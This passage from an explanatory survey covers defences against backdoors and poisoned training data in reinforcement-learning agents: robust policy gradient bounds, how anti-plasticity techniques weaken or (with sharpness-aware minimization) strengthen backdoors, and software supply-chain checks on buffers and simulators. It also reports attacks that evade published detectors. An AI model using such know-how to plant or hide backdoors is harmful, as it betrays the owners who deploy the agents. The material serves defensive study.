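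Later attacks have defeated some defences that look for triggers. When Guo and Huang tested detectors against a second type of attack, PolicyCleanse and three methods adapted from image classification scored between 0.46 and 0.51, no better than guessing, although PolicyGuard still averaged at least 0.868. The weight-editing attack in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* also evaded two published defences.

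### Learning rules that tolerate bad data

An owner who trains the agent can try to limit the influence of corrupted records. In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) considered an attacker who can arbitrarily change rewards and transitions in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training episodes. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee a gap from the best return smaller than an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. Natural policy gradient, a close relative of TRPO, limits the gap to an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if the altered rewards are bounded. Their method, which filters out suspicious records, limits it to an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, even with unlimited rewards.

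If one episode in a hundred is corrupted, these three quantities are 0.01, 0.1 and about 0.32, before multiplying by task-dependent constants. The result is a guarantee against sabotage, but it protects poorly against backdoors for two reasons. First, it is stated in terms of corrupted episodes, but backdoor attacks usually alter scattered steps. If an attacker alters 0.5% of steps at random and an episode lasts 200 steps, about 63% of episodes contain at least one altered step. Second, and more fundamentally, the guarantee covers the return on the original task. A successful backdoor leaves that return intact when the trigger is absent, so a policy can satisfy the bound and still contain a backdoor.

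*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues) certifies policies against poisoned trajectories in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. PPO keeps collecting new data with a changing policy, so these certificates do not apply to it directly.

Some common training techniques affect backdoors even though they were designed for other purposes. Neural networks tend to become less able to learn as reinforcement learning continues, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Ma and colleagues tested seven techniques that counter it, alone and in combination, across 14,664 cases with four backdoor attacks. They examined backdoors planted during the original training and those an attacker added by training a finished agent further.

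The techniques made little difference to attack success when used during the original training. Layer normalization, which keeps the signals within each layer on a similar scale, had the largest average effect, reducing attack success by 8.84%. The effects were larger on agents that had already been trained. Weight clipping, which caps the size of each weight, reduced attack success by an average of 17.46%, and spectral normalization, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, reduced it by 11.78%. According to Ma and colleagues, a backdoor often depends on a few unusually large weights, and clipping these disrupts it.

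Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which steers training toward weights where small changes barely affect the loss, was the only technique that made backdoors more effective. On simulated robots, it raised the average attack success rate on finished agents from 0.178 to 0.326, and one combination of SAM with other techniques raised it to 0.418. Ma and colleagues explain that SAM strengthens the backdoor's gradient and helps training reach weights where later changes do not disrupt the backdoor.

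Weight clipping also reduced the backdoored agents' normal performance by 20.19%, more than it reduced attack success. The techniques had little effect on normal performance when there was no attack, so an unexpected drop could alert an owner to a backdoor. But the techniques helped most against attackers who retrain a downloaded agent, where the owner has the least control, because these attackers use their own training code and can leave most of the techniques out.

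The study also points to a possible warning sign in sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. The range between its highest and lowest values was about seven times as wide in backdoored training as in normal training. An owner could watch for sudden changes in sharpness, but normal sharpness varies widely between tasks, and researchers don't yet know what else causes sudden changes. An owner who trains with SAM could not rely on this signal, because SAM flattens the loss whether or not there is a backdoor.

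### Checking the software

All these learning rules assume that the program running them is honest. An owner can test that assumption without knowing anything about the trigger.

The first control is to install only verified packages. The owner keeps a list of approved versions with a cryptographic hash for each file, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. This would have blocked the false torchtriton package for an owner who had already recorded the hash of the genuine one. Hash checking does not help if the approved version is malicious. In the 2024 attack on a Linux compression library, someone with authority to publish releases inserted the harmful code, and part of it appeared only in the release files, not in the public source repository. Owners who review source code should therefore build the package from the code they reviewed.

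Reviewers can concentrate on the few places where software writes to observations, actions, rewards or end flags. A rollout buffer has a simple job, so any code in it that draws random numbers while storing a step, or changes an image, needs an explanation. The owner can also feed known records into the buffer and check that they come out unchanged. If the buffer alters 0.02% of steps, a test with 1,000 records has only an 18% chance of detecting it, and about 15,000 records are needed for a 95% chance. Even then, the test cannot rule out code that behaves differently during real training.

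Simulators are harder to review because a physics simulator may contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code and is supposed to change the state at every step. Reviewers can switch off deliberate random disturbances, run the same starting states and actions through a second simulator, and compare the results. Small numerical differences are normal, but a robot that ignores its commands in only one simulator is suspicious.

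Isolating training machines limits who can reach the data. A machine with no internet connection and few user accounts is much harder to break into than an exposed Ray cluster. Isolation does not stop malicious code the owner has already installed. Running each component with only the permissions it needs limits what such code can reach, but a restricted simulator can still carry out an attack like Daze.

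Training a new network won't eliminate a backdoor if the altered data came from a corrupted buffer, as in TrojanentRL, or from a malicious simulator, because the same component will poison the new run too.

Retraining needs different software for every component that handles observations, actions or rewards. Two training libraries that look independent can still load the same simulator and wrappers.

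The owner can also use the new policy to investigate the old one by running both on the same recorded observations and looking for cases where the old policy assigns a high probability to an action that the new one almost never takes. Policies without backdoors also disagree sometimes, so the owner should start with disagreements that share a visual feature or lead to a large loss. This comparison can reveal the trigger only if the trigger appears in the recordings.

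Independent retraining costs at least as much as the original run. People often download policies because they cannot afford that run, and Bharti and colleagues designed their projection method for this situation.
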